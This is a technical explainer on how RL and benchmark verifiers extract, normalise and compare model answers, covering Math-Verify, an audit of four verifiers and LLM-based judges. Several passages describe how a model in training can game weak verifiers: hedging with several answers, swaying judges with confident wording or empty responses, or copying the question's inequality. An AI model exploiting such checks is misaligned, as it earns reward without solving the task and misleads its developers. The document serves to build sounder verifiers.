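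| Reject conflicts | 0% | 50% | Committing to one option, however unsure |
| Exclude conflicts from the update | no update | 50% | Nothing directly; hedges may persist |

Under the first policy, "C or B" gets the same reward as "B", so training doesn't discourage hedging as long as the model puts the better option second. Rejecting responses with conflicting answers removes the reward for hedging, but it also rejects the response that boxed 96 as an intermediate result before reaching 39. A model can learn to box only its final result, so rejections like this should become rarer during training. In a benchmark, where the model can't adapt, the same rule would mark some correct answers wrong.

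Marking a response as "no answer" usually has the same effect on training as marking it wrong, since both earn 0. A guess with any chance of success therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting uncertainty. NVIDIA still recommends recording whether extraction succeeded separately from whether the answer matched, so that developers can tell a faulty parser from a model that gets questions wrong.

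If a model states an answer and then revises it, taking the first match would score the abandoned answer and ignore the revision. All five of Jo and colleagues' rules take the last match for this reason. As the price example showed, this works only if the model words the revision in a way the pattern matches. Requiring the response to end at the answer avoids the problem, because no revision can follow it.

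### Answers that appear only in the reasoning

Sometimes a model finds the answer in its chain of thought but leaves it out of the text that follows. Searching the whole response gives credit for that work. But many products hide the chain of thought, so the user would see no answer, and this way of scoring doesn't train the model to provide one. Searching only the text after the chain of thought rewards what the user receives, but it marks some solved problems wrong.

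Searching the whole response can also miss a valid final answer. In one output from Qwen3-32B, Jo and colleagues' "answer is X" rule matched a phrase inside the reasoning and missed the final answer that followed, which gave an option's text in a box. The rule that takes the last capital letter returned C, which was a unit of measurement.

### Responses that reach the length limit

A response that reaches the length limit before its final answer usually earns 0, although a loose rule may still extract an answer from it. Jo and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% stopped in the middle of the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the last-letter rule returned an option for nearly all of these unfinished responses and was wrong in 54% of them. For Qwen3-14B, a rule that needed an explicit phrase found no answer in 44% and was wrong in 23%.

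A reward of 0 penalises every token of an unfinished response, including correct reasoning. The main alternative is masking, which leaves the response out of the update. Take a group of four with one right answer, one wrong answer and two truncated responses. There are three ways to treat the truncated ones:

| Treatment | Advantage, right | Advantage, wrong | Advantage, each truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
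| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Count as 0 in the average, then mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Remove before averaging | +1 | −1 | none |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the masking in *DAPO*, the training recipe that also discards groups with equal rewards. The loss includes only responses that contain an end marker. A softer alternative subtracts a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit:

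$$r_i \leftarrow r_i - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \frac{|o_i| - L_{\text{cache}}}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}}\right)$$

Here |oᵢ| is the response's length, L_cache is the length at which the penalty starts, L_max is the limit and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty starts at 16,000 tokens, the limit is 20,000 and λ is 1, an 18,000-token response with the right answer gets a reward of 0.5.

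Penalising truncation shortens responses. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses reached the length limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted. The paper warns that the penalty also selects against useful long reasoning. Some researchers want shorter reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) encourages it with a simple reward, giving 1 only to answers that are both correct and within a length threshold.

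Whether masking improves accuracy seems to depend on the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which trained models for mathematics and code, found that masking helped less at 16,000 tokens than under a shorter limit, and that the gain almost vanished at 24,000. With a limit of 64,000 tokens at test time, the model trained without masking did better, particularly on code, even though its responses were shorter. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques on Qwen3 models, likewise found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens and a much smaller one at 20,000.

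*Part I* attributes the difference to what the truncated responses contain. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many contain sound reasoning that was cut off, so penalising them punishes good work. With a limit of 20,000, more are repetitive text that would never have ended. This suggests masking only some truncated responses, which *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tried with coding models. It masked a truncated response only if the response met further conditions, including that it was not repetitive and its answer was not incorrect. Masking every truncated response made response length grow faster, and performance rose quickly and then fell. Selective masking was more stable and ended with higher performance than either full masking or none.

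### Forcing an answer

A program can also make the model give a final answer. If the reasoning is unfinished, the program ends it, adds a prefix such as "Answer:" and lets the model continue. Jo and colleagues add a prefix for every response, finished or not. They give the model the original question, its previous output and the prefix, with its reasoning mode off. For multiple-choice questions, they can then compare the probabilities of the option letters without using a pattern to search the long text.

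On MMLU, forcing an answer raised the scores of the five models by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points over the best extraction rule for each. In a sample of 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, people who read the reasoning sided with the forced answer far more often. Much of the gain therefore came from recovering answers that the rules had missed.

But the score no longer measures only the original response. Suppose the baker response stops after "12 × 8 = 96, and he sells 57". The number 39 is not in the text, but a model that can subtract 57 from 96 without writing it out may still give it after the prefix. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a forced answer can differ from one stated explicitly in the response. And if the program always picks the most probable letter, no response is ever scored as "no answer", so a model that can only guess still gets about a quarter of four-option questions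 right.

Their test with different models reading the same reasoning shows how much the reader can contribute. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters scored 86.9% when reading Qwen3-32B's reasoning, almost the same as Qwen3-32B's own 87.1%, so the reader did little more than find the answer. But Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% when reading the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with the Llama model's own 68.8%. The stronger reader probably corrected some answers instead of just finding them. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend that each model read its own reasoning.

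Rewarding the forced answer during training would reinforce an unfinished response, and the model would not learn to finish by itself. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes separate supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to finish. The team made the training data by closing the reasoning of 10,709 long responses at 20,000 tokens. Training on the full text made reasoning longer, possibly because the model learned habits such as starting one idea after another with "Alternatively". The team therefore trained only on the tag that closes the reasoning and the marker that ends the response.

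### Constraining the output

With constrained decoding, software enforces the format while the model writes. At each step, it gives zero probability to every token that would break the format and rescales the remaining probabilities. If only the letters A to D can follow "Answer:", the verifier always finds one of them.

Allowing only the letters A to D after "Answer:" can hide what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 2%, C 1%, A and D close to zero, and "None of these" most of the rest. Under the constraint, B rises to about 67%. The output looks like an ordinary choice of B, although without the constraint the model would almost always have rejected all four options. In reinforcement learning, the program must also apply the constraint when it computes token probabilities for the update. Otherwise it uses a probability of 2% for B, although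 the sampler chose B with a probability of about 67%.

The timing of the constraint also matters, because a model constrained from the first token has no room to reason. Jo and colleagues compared choosing the most probable option letter immediately with reasoning first and extracting the answer afterwards. Answering immediately lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.7 to 11.8 percentage points, even though the results with reasoning still included extraction errors. A program can avoid this loss by leaving the chain of thought free and constraining only the final answer.

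## Normalising answers and deciding whether two are the same

Extraction returns a string, such as "39 rolls." or `\frac{12}{36}`, and the verifier must decide whether it means the same as the reference answer. Rule-based verifiers usually compare the text first. If the texts differ, they compare numerical values and then check for algebraic equivalence. Each step recovers correct answers that the previous one would miss, but also adds ways for a wrong answer to pass.

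### Strings, numbers and algebra

String clean-up rewrites both answers by fixed rules and then compares them character by character. Typical rules delete spaces, dollar signs and thousands separators, or replace `\dfrac` with `\frac`, which differs only in the size of the printed fraction.

Numeric comparison converts both answers to numbers and treats them as the same if they are close enough. Requiring exact equality would reject some correct answers, because computers store most decimals approximately and because people and models round.

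Symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra system, most often the Python library SymPy. The system turns each string into an algebraic expression, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is 0, the expressions are equal.

Three pairs of answers show what each layer can do:

| Pair | String | Numeric | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/36 and 1/3 | different | equal (both 0.333…) | difference is 0 |
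| 0.5 and `\frac{1}{2}` | different, without a special rule | equal (both 0.5) | difference is 0 |
| (x−1)² and x²−2x+1 | different | no result | difference is 0 |

The results in the numeric column hold only if the program can parse fractions. NVIDIA's example code uses Python's built-in conversion, which parses "0.5" but fails on "12/36" and `\frac{1}{2}`. Unless an earlier step computes the division, the function returns no match, and only a symbolic layer can still match the answer.

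The expressions in the third pair depend on x, so a program could compare them by trying several values. At x = 5 both give 16. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of x, so agreement at three would prove they are equivalent. Computer algebra can show this directly by expanding (x−1)² and subtracting the other expression to get zero.

Simplification doesn't always work. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide, for every expression built from ordinary functions such as sine and absolute value, whether it equals 0. A more common problem is that the software hangs on a strange expression, so NVIDIA advises a time limit.

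Some graders don't simplify certain expressions. OpenAI's *PRM800K*, a collection of human-labelled solutions to MATH problems, came with a grader that OpenAI calls conservative because it sometimes rejects correct answers, though it might also accept wrong ones. Cobi Inc's *Math Grader* follows the same design and rejects some correct answers because its code doesn't simplify expressions with more than two different letters. If the reference is a + b + c and the model writes c + b + a, the strings differ and the grader rejects the answer without checking the algebra.

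Equations also need a separate rule, because subtraction only tests whether two expressions are equal. For example, x + y − 2 = 0 and 2x + 2y − 4 = 0 describe the same line, but subtracting one left side from the other doesn't give 0.

### Choosing a tolerance

For a reference answer b, a relative tolerance t accepts any answer a with

$$|a - b| \le t\,|b|$$

If t is 10⁻⁴, the allowed error is 0.01% of the reference, as in Xin's example of 10,001 passing for 10,000. The same verifier rejects 0.333 for 1/3, a difference of 0.1% that may be ordinary rounding. The allowed error grows with the reference:

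| Reference | Allowed error | Whole numbers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.0039 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | none |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 |

With a smaller relative tolerance, answers that are off by one still pass, but only when the numbers are larger. The tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in NVIDIA's example accepts such errors from a million upwards. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, which documents another mathematics grader, gives a default of 10⁻⁹, so they pass from a billion upwards.

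A relative tolerance allows almost no error near zero, so programs often add an absolute tolerance, which accepts any difference below a fixed size. NVIDIA's example sets this to 10⁻⁶ as well. That is harmless for the baker's rolls, but the same code would accept 0 for the charge of an electron, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Rounding can have a similar effect. The Math-Verify wrapper from CAMEL-AI, an open-source project for AI agents, rounds decimals to six places by default.

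NVIDIA recommends basing the tolerance on the task's units and expected precision. For whole-number references, the simplest rule is to require an exact match. Grading code posted by the Hugging Face user hjkim00 uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and includes a comment that the setting significantly affects results on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. A disabled option in the code rounds the model's answer before comparing it with a whole-number reference. Rounding would reject 10,001 for 10,000 but accept 39.4 for 39.

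### How Math-Verify compares answers

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is an open-source Python library that combines the three layers. Its documentation describes the process as follows:

1. Extraction tries patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the last match comes first. The library returns the first candidate that it can convert into a SymPy expression.
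2. Parsing repairs common faults, such as `frac13` for 1/3. It also drops units, turns 10% into 0.1 and reduces "x = 1" to 1. A formal grammar then converts the LaTeX into SymPy.
3. Comparison starts with the strings and the basic structure of the expressions, which is enough to match a + b with b + a. For numeric expressions, it checks whether the values agree to a set precision and whether the difference simplifies to 0. Separate rules handle sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities.

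The first step can turn a parsing failure into a wrong answer. If the model's real answer doesn't parse, the library may try another match, such as a number from the working, and compare that instead.

The library replaced an older parser on Hugging Face's public ranking of language models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of the old parser's errors. The parser rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1, and it read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. If the reference went through the same parser, every equation ending in "= 0" would match every other.

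Math-Verify's result can depend on which answer is the reference. The library accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face designed it this way because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question.

Chains of equations show a similar asymmetry. The library accepts "a + 2z = 2z + a = 101" when the reference is 101, but rejects a bare 101 when the reference is the chain. It assumes that the reference is already in the preferred form, so a badly formatted answer key causes false negatives even when the model's answer is well formatted.

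Hugging Face recommends stricter settings for training than for benchmarks. In particular, it advises turning off the repair of malformed operators, so that a model gets no reward for `frac13` and learns to write valid LaTeX.

Developers also need to check that the library is running. PyTorch's reward code for MATH uses Math-Verify if it is installed. Otherwise, it strips whitespace from the ends of the answers and compares them as strings. The same training script could therefore accept 12/36 for 1/3 on one machine and reject it on another.

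### Sameness depends on the question

Most clean-up rules are right for some questions and wrong for others:

| Rule | Correct answer it recovers | Wrong answer it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Delete units | "39 rolls" for 39 | 5 cm for 5 m |
| Delete commas in numbers | 10,000 for 10000 | the pair (1,234) for 1234 |
| Delete all punctuation | "Washington, D.C." for "Washington DC" | 25 for 2.5 |
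| Ignore order | {2, 1} for {1, 2} | the point (2, 1) for (1, 2) |
| Rename variables | 2k for 2n, as the form of an even number | b/a for a/b |
| Simplify | 12/36 for 1/3 | x²−2x+1, when the task is to factorise it |

The verifier wrongly rejects the answers in the second column if it lacks the rule, and wrongly accepts those in the third if it applies the rule everywhere.

The last row is the most serious for training. If the question is "Factorise x²−2x+1" and the reference is (x−1)², a purely symbolic comparison accepts x²−2x+1 as a correct answer. Even the baker problem has this weakness, since "12 × 8 − 57" equals 39. Cobi Inc's grader prevents this by requiring a whole number whenever the reference is one. It also requires fractions in lowest terms, so by design it rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. Whether that is a false negative depends on whether the question asked for a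 simplified fraction.

Software for marking students' work has dealt with this problem for longer. STACK, an online assessment system for mathematics, lets the question writer choose from several tests. The strictest requires the two expressions to have the same structure. A looser one allows reordering. STACK's *Rules-based answer tests* explains that under this test a + b equals b + a, but x + x does not equal 2x. A still looser test requires only algebraic equivalence, and the loosest accepts two expressions if a substitution can make them match.

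Other tests check the form of an answer. One STACK test requires a single fraction that is algebraically equivalent to the teacher's answer. Another, *LowestTerms*, gives 2/4 no marks. An RLVR verifier could also check form by storing the required form with each reference answer. When the question requires a particular form, that form is part of the choice D(y).

#### Pairs, intervals and sets

Without context, (1, 2) could mean a pair of numbers, such as the coordinates of a point, or the open interval from 1 to 2. If the model and the answer key use the same notation, a verifier can compare their answers without determining which is meant. If the key has (1, 2) but the model uses different notation, the verifier needs the intended meaning, because it should accept "1 < x < 2" only for the interval and "x = 1, y = 2" only for the point.

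Cobi Inc's grader also requires the outer brackets to match, because the interval [1, 2] includes its endpoints and (1, 2) doesn't. A model that writes the point (1, 2) as [1, 2] would fail that check because of its notation, even if its coordinates were correct.

Order and repetition do not matter in a set. Math-Verify's documentation gives {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4} as a matching pair. A list "in increasing order" is not a set, even if the model writes it in braces.

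#### Units and percentages

A verifier can safely drop the unit from an answer if the question specifies it, as in "How many centimetres long is the rope?" If the question leaves the unit open, dropping it causes the verifier to accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. With "5 m" as the reference, it accepts "5 cm" and rejects "500 cm". Converting both lengths to metres before comparing them prevents both errors.

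The mathematics parser in Ant Group's *AReaL* (2025), a reinforcement learning system, includes "mph", "kmph" and "monkey" in its list of unit words. Deleting "mph" and "kmph" from answers would make the parser treat 60 miles per hour and 60 kilometres per hour as the same answer.

Percentages are somewhat like units. A verifier that reads 10% as 0.1 will match it to a reference answer of 0.1. Without a further rule, it will not match 10% to a reference of 10, which is how an answer key might record the answer to "What percentage of the rolls…?" Accepting answers 100 times too large or too small fixes this, but it also accepts 0.5 when the reference is 50. HKUST NLP's grader uses a separate tolerance of 0.001, a million times looser than its ordinary relative tolerance, to compare percentages with decimals, such as 99% with 0.99.

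#### Option letters and free text

If a model writes out an option instead of its letter, such as "4% lower" for B in the earlier question about the shop's prices, the verifier can look up the text in the list of options and return the letter.

This works only if the clean-up keeps the options distinct. NVIDIA's example for text answers converts everything to lower case, deletes punctuation and removes the words "a", "an" and "the". It suits names of people and places, but it would make the options 2.5 and 25 identical and turn the letter A into an empty string. A developer can find such collisions by normalising the options of every question and looking for duplicates.

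Free-text answers can't be matched to a fixed list of options. NVIDIA suggests storing accepted aliases with the reference answer, and warns that automatically replacing synonyms can make different answers count as the same. Liu and colleagues clean up variable names, units and other notation as part of their reward, and accept a response if it matches any of the cleaned reference answers.

Some tool arguments are also free text. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the choices a model would make at different points in its reasoning. They compared tool names as labels, but two search queries rarely have the same wording, so they counted queries as the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.9.

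As with a numeric tolerance, two queries can both match a third without matching each other. Queries with similar wording can also ask for different things, as with "trains from Leeds to York" and "trains from York to Leeds". Comparing the search results would be a more direct test, but Datta and colleagues did not run the searches, and results can change between runs.

### An audit of four verifiers

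Measuring a verifier's mistakes normally requires someone to judge which answers are correct. In the September 2026 audit, Xin avoided this by constructing answers whose correct verdict is known in advance. For example, a reference answer keeps its meaning when a full stop is added, so rejecting the result is a false negative. Adding 1 to a number changes the answer, so accepting the result is a false positive.

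Xin wrote 43 transformations in 14 groups and applied them to 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 of these came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. The other 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. Four verifier configurations then produced 307,420 verdicts:

- a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of code
- a cascade that compares strings, then numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then SymPy expressions
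- Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX
- Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions such as 1/2

Xin scored each verifier only on the answer forms it is meant to handle. For example, the string normaliser can't do algebra, so its rejection of 12/36 for 1/3 doesn't count against it. This is fairer in one way, but it means the headline acceptance rates cover different sets of answers. The last column of the table below adds the excluded forms back, using the rejection rates Xin reports for them.

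| Verifier | Variants in its scope | Accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted, all 31,266 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

All these variants are correct, so a perfect verifier would accept every one. The range from 53.8% to 95.2%, which Xin describes as a spread on identical inputs, comes from inputs that were not all identical. When the inputs are identical, the string normaliser no longer outperforms the cascade, and the plain Math-Verify setting falls further behind.

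The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the variants. Much of the disagreement arose because the plain setting was given LaTeX, which it isn't designed to read. Even so, reporting only that Math-Verify was used omits a setting that can change the verdict on about half of such answers.

#### Full stops and line breaks

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% of those of the plain setting. Both settings rejected `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop or a line break. Earlier accounts had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, so Xin's result suggests a much easier repair, which is to strip such characters before comparing. (The repair has to be selective, since deleting the final mark from "5!" turns 120 into 5.)

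Whitespace and punctuation variants accounted for 93.0% of the failures partly because they made up half of the 31,266 variants tested. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of them and a similar share, 37.5%, of the variants involving sets. Sets contributed only 3.8% of the failures because there were just 634 such variants.

The configuration may also differ from normal use. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the library's default, but Hugging Face's documentation lists both LaTeX and plain expressions as the default. According to the documentation, LaTeX must also be inside a mathematical environment, such as a pair of dollar signs, and Xin's printed examples have none. Some of the rejections may therefore come from how the audit presented the answers.

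#### Errors that depend on size

Xin also gave the verifiers 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. Three verifiers rejected them all. The cascade rejected all those with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted the rest, as expected from its relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

The cascade's average false positive rate on this test was 16.0%, which depends entirely on how many large reference answers the test contained. The fault would rarely appear on GSM8K, where most answers are small, but it could affect nearly every question in a set of counting problems with large answers.

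#### Rejection and no verdict

The cascade accepted 87.3% of the correct variants and rejected none. In the remaining 12.7% of cases it failed to parse the answer and returned no verdict. This happened with all 634 sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions.

Computer algebra can easily show that 12/36 equals 1/3, but the cascade never reached its algebra step for unreduced fractions. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted all of these fractions, while its plain setting and the string normaliser rejected them all.

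In training, a rejection, which points to a fault in the comparison, often looks the same as a missing verdict, which points to the parser or a time limit. *math rubric*, which documents a reward component built on Math-Verify, specifies a reward of 0 for any parsing exception. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, Math-Verify has, since version 0.8.0, recorded errors only in its debugging log unless the developer turns on an option to raise them.

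Crashes can also make a verifier look better than it is. If it crashes on every wrong answer of some kind and the program counts each crash as a rejection, its false positive rate for that kind is 0%. Xin therefore reports the share of inputs that received a verdict separately from the accuracy of the verdicts.

#### From the audit to real responses

Xin did not train any models, so the audit doesn't show how much these mistakes affect learning, and it doesn't estimate any model's benchmark score. Models may rarely write some of the variants, and prompt instructions can make others rarer. The audit covers only open-source verifiers, and deciding which forms each one is meant to handle involved judgement.

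Xin repeated the analysis without the synthetic references. Acceptance was 57.5% for the plain Math-Verify setting, 84.1% for the LaTeX setting, 87.8% for the string normaliser and 88.3% for the cascade. Xin concludes that the order stays the same, but the string normaliser loses more than seven points and falls from first to second, behind the cascade. The large gap between the two Math-Verify settings remains.

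To estimate a verifier's false negative rate on real responses, one also needs to know how often the model uses each form:

$$\text{false negative rate} = \sum_k f_k\, e_k$$

Here f_k is the share of the model's correct answers written in form k, and e_k is the rate at which the verifier rejects that form. If the verifier rejects 37% of correct answers with stray punctuation, and 1% of the model's correct answers have it, the verifier rejects 0.37% of all correct answers for this reason. If the model ends half its correct answers with a full stop inside the answer tags, that share rises to 18.5%.

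### Testing a verifier

A reader can apply Xin's method to any verifier on an ordinary computer, without a language model. The first test compares every reference answer with itself. If an answer fails this test, no response can reliably earn the reward for that question.

The next step is to write variants that must pass and near misses that must fail. For the baker question and a few others, the list might start like this:

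| Reference | Must accept | Must reject |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "39.", "39" with a line break, "39.0", "39 rolls" | 38, −39, 3.9, "12 × 8 − 57" |
| 10,000 | 10000, `10{,}000` | 10,001, 9,999 |
| 1/3 | `\frac{1}{3}`, `\dfrac{1}{3}` | 3, 0.3, 1/30 |
| 5 m | 500 cm, "5 metres" | 5 cm, 5 |
| (x−1)², factorised | (1−x)², (x−1)(x−1) | x²−2x+1 |

Some entries require a policy decision. A developer might accept 5 when the reference answer is 5 m, or 12/36 when it is 1/3, but should decide this from the question before seeing the verifier's result. NVIDIA also recommends testing empty and malformed answers, responses with several final answers, and extreme numbers.

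The test program should record "accepted", "rejected" and "no verdict" separately and count them by type of variant, because an overall average would hide a fault like the one at 10,000. The number of variants also matters, because even if 300 variants of one type produce no failures, the true failure rate for that type could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level.

Finally, the developer should extract a few hundred answers from the model that will be trained or tested and count how often each form appears. These counts supply the f_k in the formula and often reveal forms that nobody thought to include. The results apply only to the configuration used, so Xin recommends reporting the verifier's name, version, extraction settings and runtime with any accuracy figure.

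## Using a language model to read or compare answers

Rules can't cover every way of wording an answer. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks whether a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and a model answered "stopped". String rules and algebra can't match the two, but a language model that reads the question can.

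### Extracting, comparing and judging

A language model can do three different jobs in a verifier:

| Job | What the model reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting | question and whole response | the final answer, which rules then compare |
| Comparing | question, reference answer and extracted answer | a verdict |
| Judging | question, reference answer and whole response | a verdict |

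An extractor's prompt should not include the reference answer. If it includes a reference answer of 39, the extractor may return a 39 from the intermediate steps of a response whose final answer is 49. Even without the reference answer, the extractor may solve the problem itself instead of extracting the response's answer, as the stronger extractor in Jo and colleagues' experiment probably did.

A comparer sees only the final answer, which may be as short as "49", so the model being trained has little text with which to sway it. A judge also reads the working, including confident phrasing and claims to have checked the result, and training can shape any of this text to raise the reward. Some model judges even accept responses with no content, which a model in training can learn to exploit. A comparer loses its protection if the model can write a paragraph inside the answer box, so the answer's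 length also needs a limit.

A comparer that sees only the extracted answer can't recover from a faulty extraction. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of showing more text on 3,989 science and mathematics questions, using responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B that averaged 4,553 tokens. One trained verifier with 9 billion parameters agreed with the human labels on 89.07% of questions when it saw only the boxed answer, and on 90.96% when it saw the whole response. (The overall scores match the subject scores only if biology has about 250 questions, though the paper describes about 1,000.) QwQ-32B had not been trained against this verifier, so the test doesn't show how far the extra text could mislead the verifier.

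### Consulting a small model after a rejection

Xu and colleagues measured how many of the responses rejected by a rule-based verifier were correct. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered each Big-Math problem four times. The researchers kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program, marked wrong. They counted a response as correct only if two larger language models both approved it. Both models approved 87,000 responses, or 38.5%.

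This is a share of the rejected responses that contained a boxed answer, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the 87,000 are closer to 9% of the total. Neither percentage is the false negative rate, which is a share of all correct responses.

The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake, so the two models rarely approved a wrong answer, though the check doesn't measure how many correct answers they missed. Whether an approval is right can also depend on the question. The paper's examples of false negatives include 85.71 for 600/7, which would be wrong if the question asked for an exact value, and 1.3% for 1.27%, which would be wrong if it asked for two decimal places.

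Ordinary language in the answer or reference was the most common cause of these rejections, followed by formatting and then notation. In an audit that used constructed variants and different verifiers, Xin attributed most such rejections to whitespace and punctuation.

Judging every rejected response with two large models would take too much computation during training. Xu and colleagues therefore trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 labelled examples. It reads the question, the reference and the boxed answer, and returns "True" or "False". The training program runs TinyV only when Prime Verifier has rejected an answer, so it added only 6% to the computation needed for training. A version that wrote out an analysis before its verdict gave similar results but lengthened the run from 18.7 hours to 53.7.

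To test the effect on learning, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, with and without TinyV:

| Base model | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| General | with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Mathematics | Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
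| Mathematics | with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, the researchers' own set of 250 questions with answers that rule-based checking tends to mark incorrectly. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 percentage points for the general model and 1.6 for the mathematics model, and Prime Verifier alone did better in two of the six comparisons. Those three tests may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier also marked them and would reject some correct answers. But Prime Verifier had already rejected correct answers to all 5,000 training questions, so the gain on ordinary training data is probably smaller.

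The training logs help to explain the gain. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong in 50% of the groups, whereas the larger models did so in 35%. In the 15% that make up the difference, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once, but every response earned 0, so the group produced no update.

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives make each update smaller. One step of the proof holds only if faulty and correct rewards raise the success rate by the same amount. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that faulty rewards slow learning, so the logs are better evidence than the proof.

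### Judges that read the whole response

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used 43,204 labelled responses to train 14 judges, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to read a whole response and return "correct" or "incorrect". To make the judges less dependent on wording, they changed option letters to numerals, replaced mathematical answers with equivalent expressions and rephrased the sentences that stated the answer.

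The labels determine what such a judge learns to accept. In the question about the shop's prices, the correct answer is B, "4% lower", and C is "4% higher". If a response ends with "B, 4% higher", a rule that extracts the letter would mark it right. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to go by the content when it conflicts with the letter, so their judges should learn to mark it wrong.

The researchers then tested the judges on 6,468 responses to questions from seven datasets that they had not used in training:

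| Verifier | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 55.5% | 87.7% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 96.2% | 94.8% |

The gap of about 40 points between Math-Verify and xVerify comes mostly from questions that Math-Verify isn't designed for, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. The gap is 4 to 8 points on mathematics.

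GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as the best of the trained judges but cost $13.09 for a test set of 6,122 responses. At that price per response, judging the 5.3 million responses in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run would cost about $11,300.

#### A judge that writes nothing

A judge can score an answer without generating text. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder, a kind of language model that reads its whole input at once, to return only the probability that the answer is correct. The encoder has 210 million parameters and takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor.

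They first measured the errors that occur without a judge. They asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and searched for that phrase. On mathematics, the search failed on more than 60% of the responses from Llama 3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen3-32B. These parsing failures lowered the Llama model's measured accuracy by 29.0 percentage points, and later comparison errors brought the total loss to 30.4 points.

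On questions about a passage of text, the search almost always found Gemma 3 27B's answer, but the model's measured accuracy was still 28.7 points too low. Its answers were often wordier than the reference, and the comparison rejected them. A better extractor would therefore have recovered almost none of Gemma's loss, though it would have recovered most of the Llama model's.

The encoder reduced both kinds of error:

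| Task | Patterns and rules | Encoder | Encoder without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

The last column shows that the encoder judged mathematics answers just as well without the question. For passages, where the question helps to show whether a differently worded answer is enough, leaving it out lowered the score by 5 points.

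These percentages measure agreement with a larger language model, Nemotron-Super, which also labelled the encoder's million training examples. To check the labels, 11 people made 3,212 judgements and agreed with Nemotron-Super on 97.5% of them. If A_S is a verifier's agreement with the model's labels and ρ is the model's agreement with people, the paper estimates the verifier's agreement with people as

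$$A_H = (2\rho - 1)\,A_S + 1 - \rho$$

This assumes that the verifier is equally likely to match the model's label whether or not that label is right. For multiple choice, it lowers the encoder's score from 97.7% to about 95.3%.

People and the model disagreed in 80 cases. About a third involved ambiguous answers, and 22% involved long responses with several intermediate answers that led the model to make mistakes. Human misreadings accounted for 19% and the model's misreadings for 17%.

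### Testing judges on human labels

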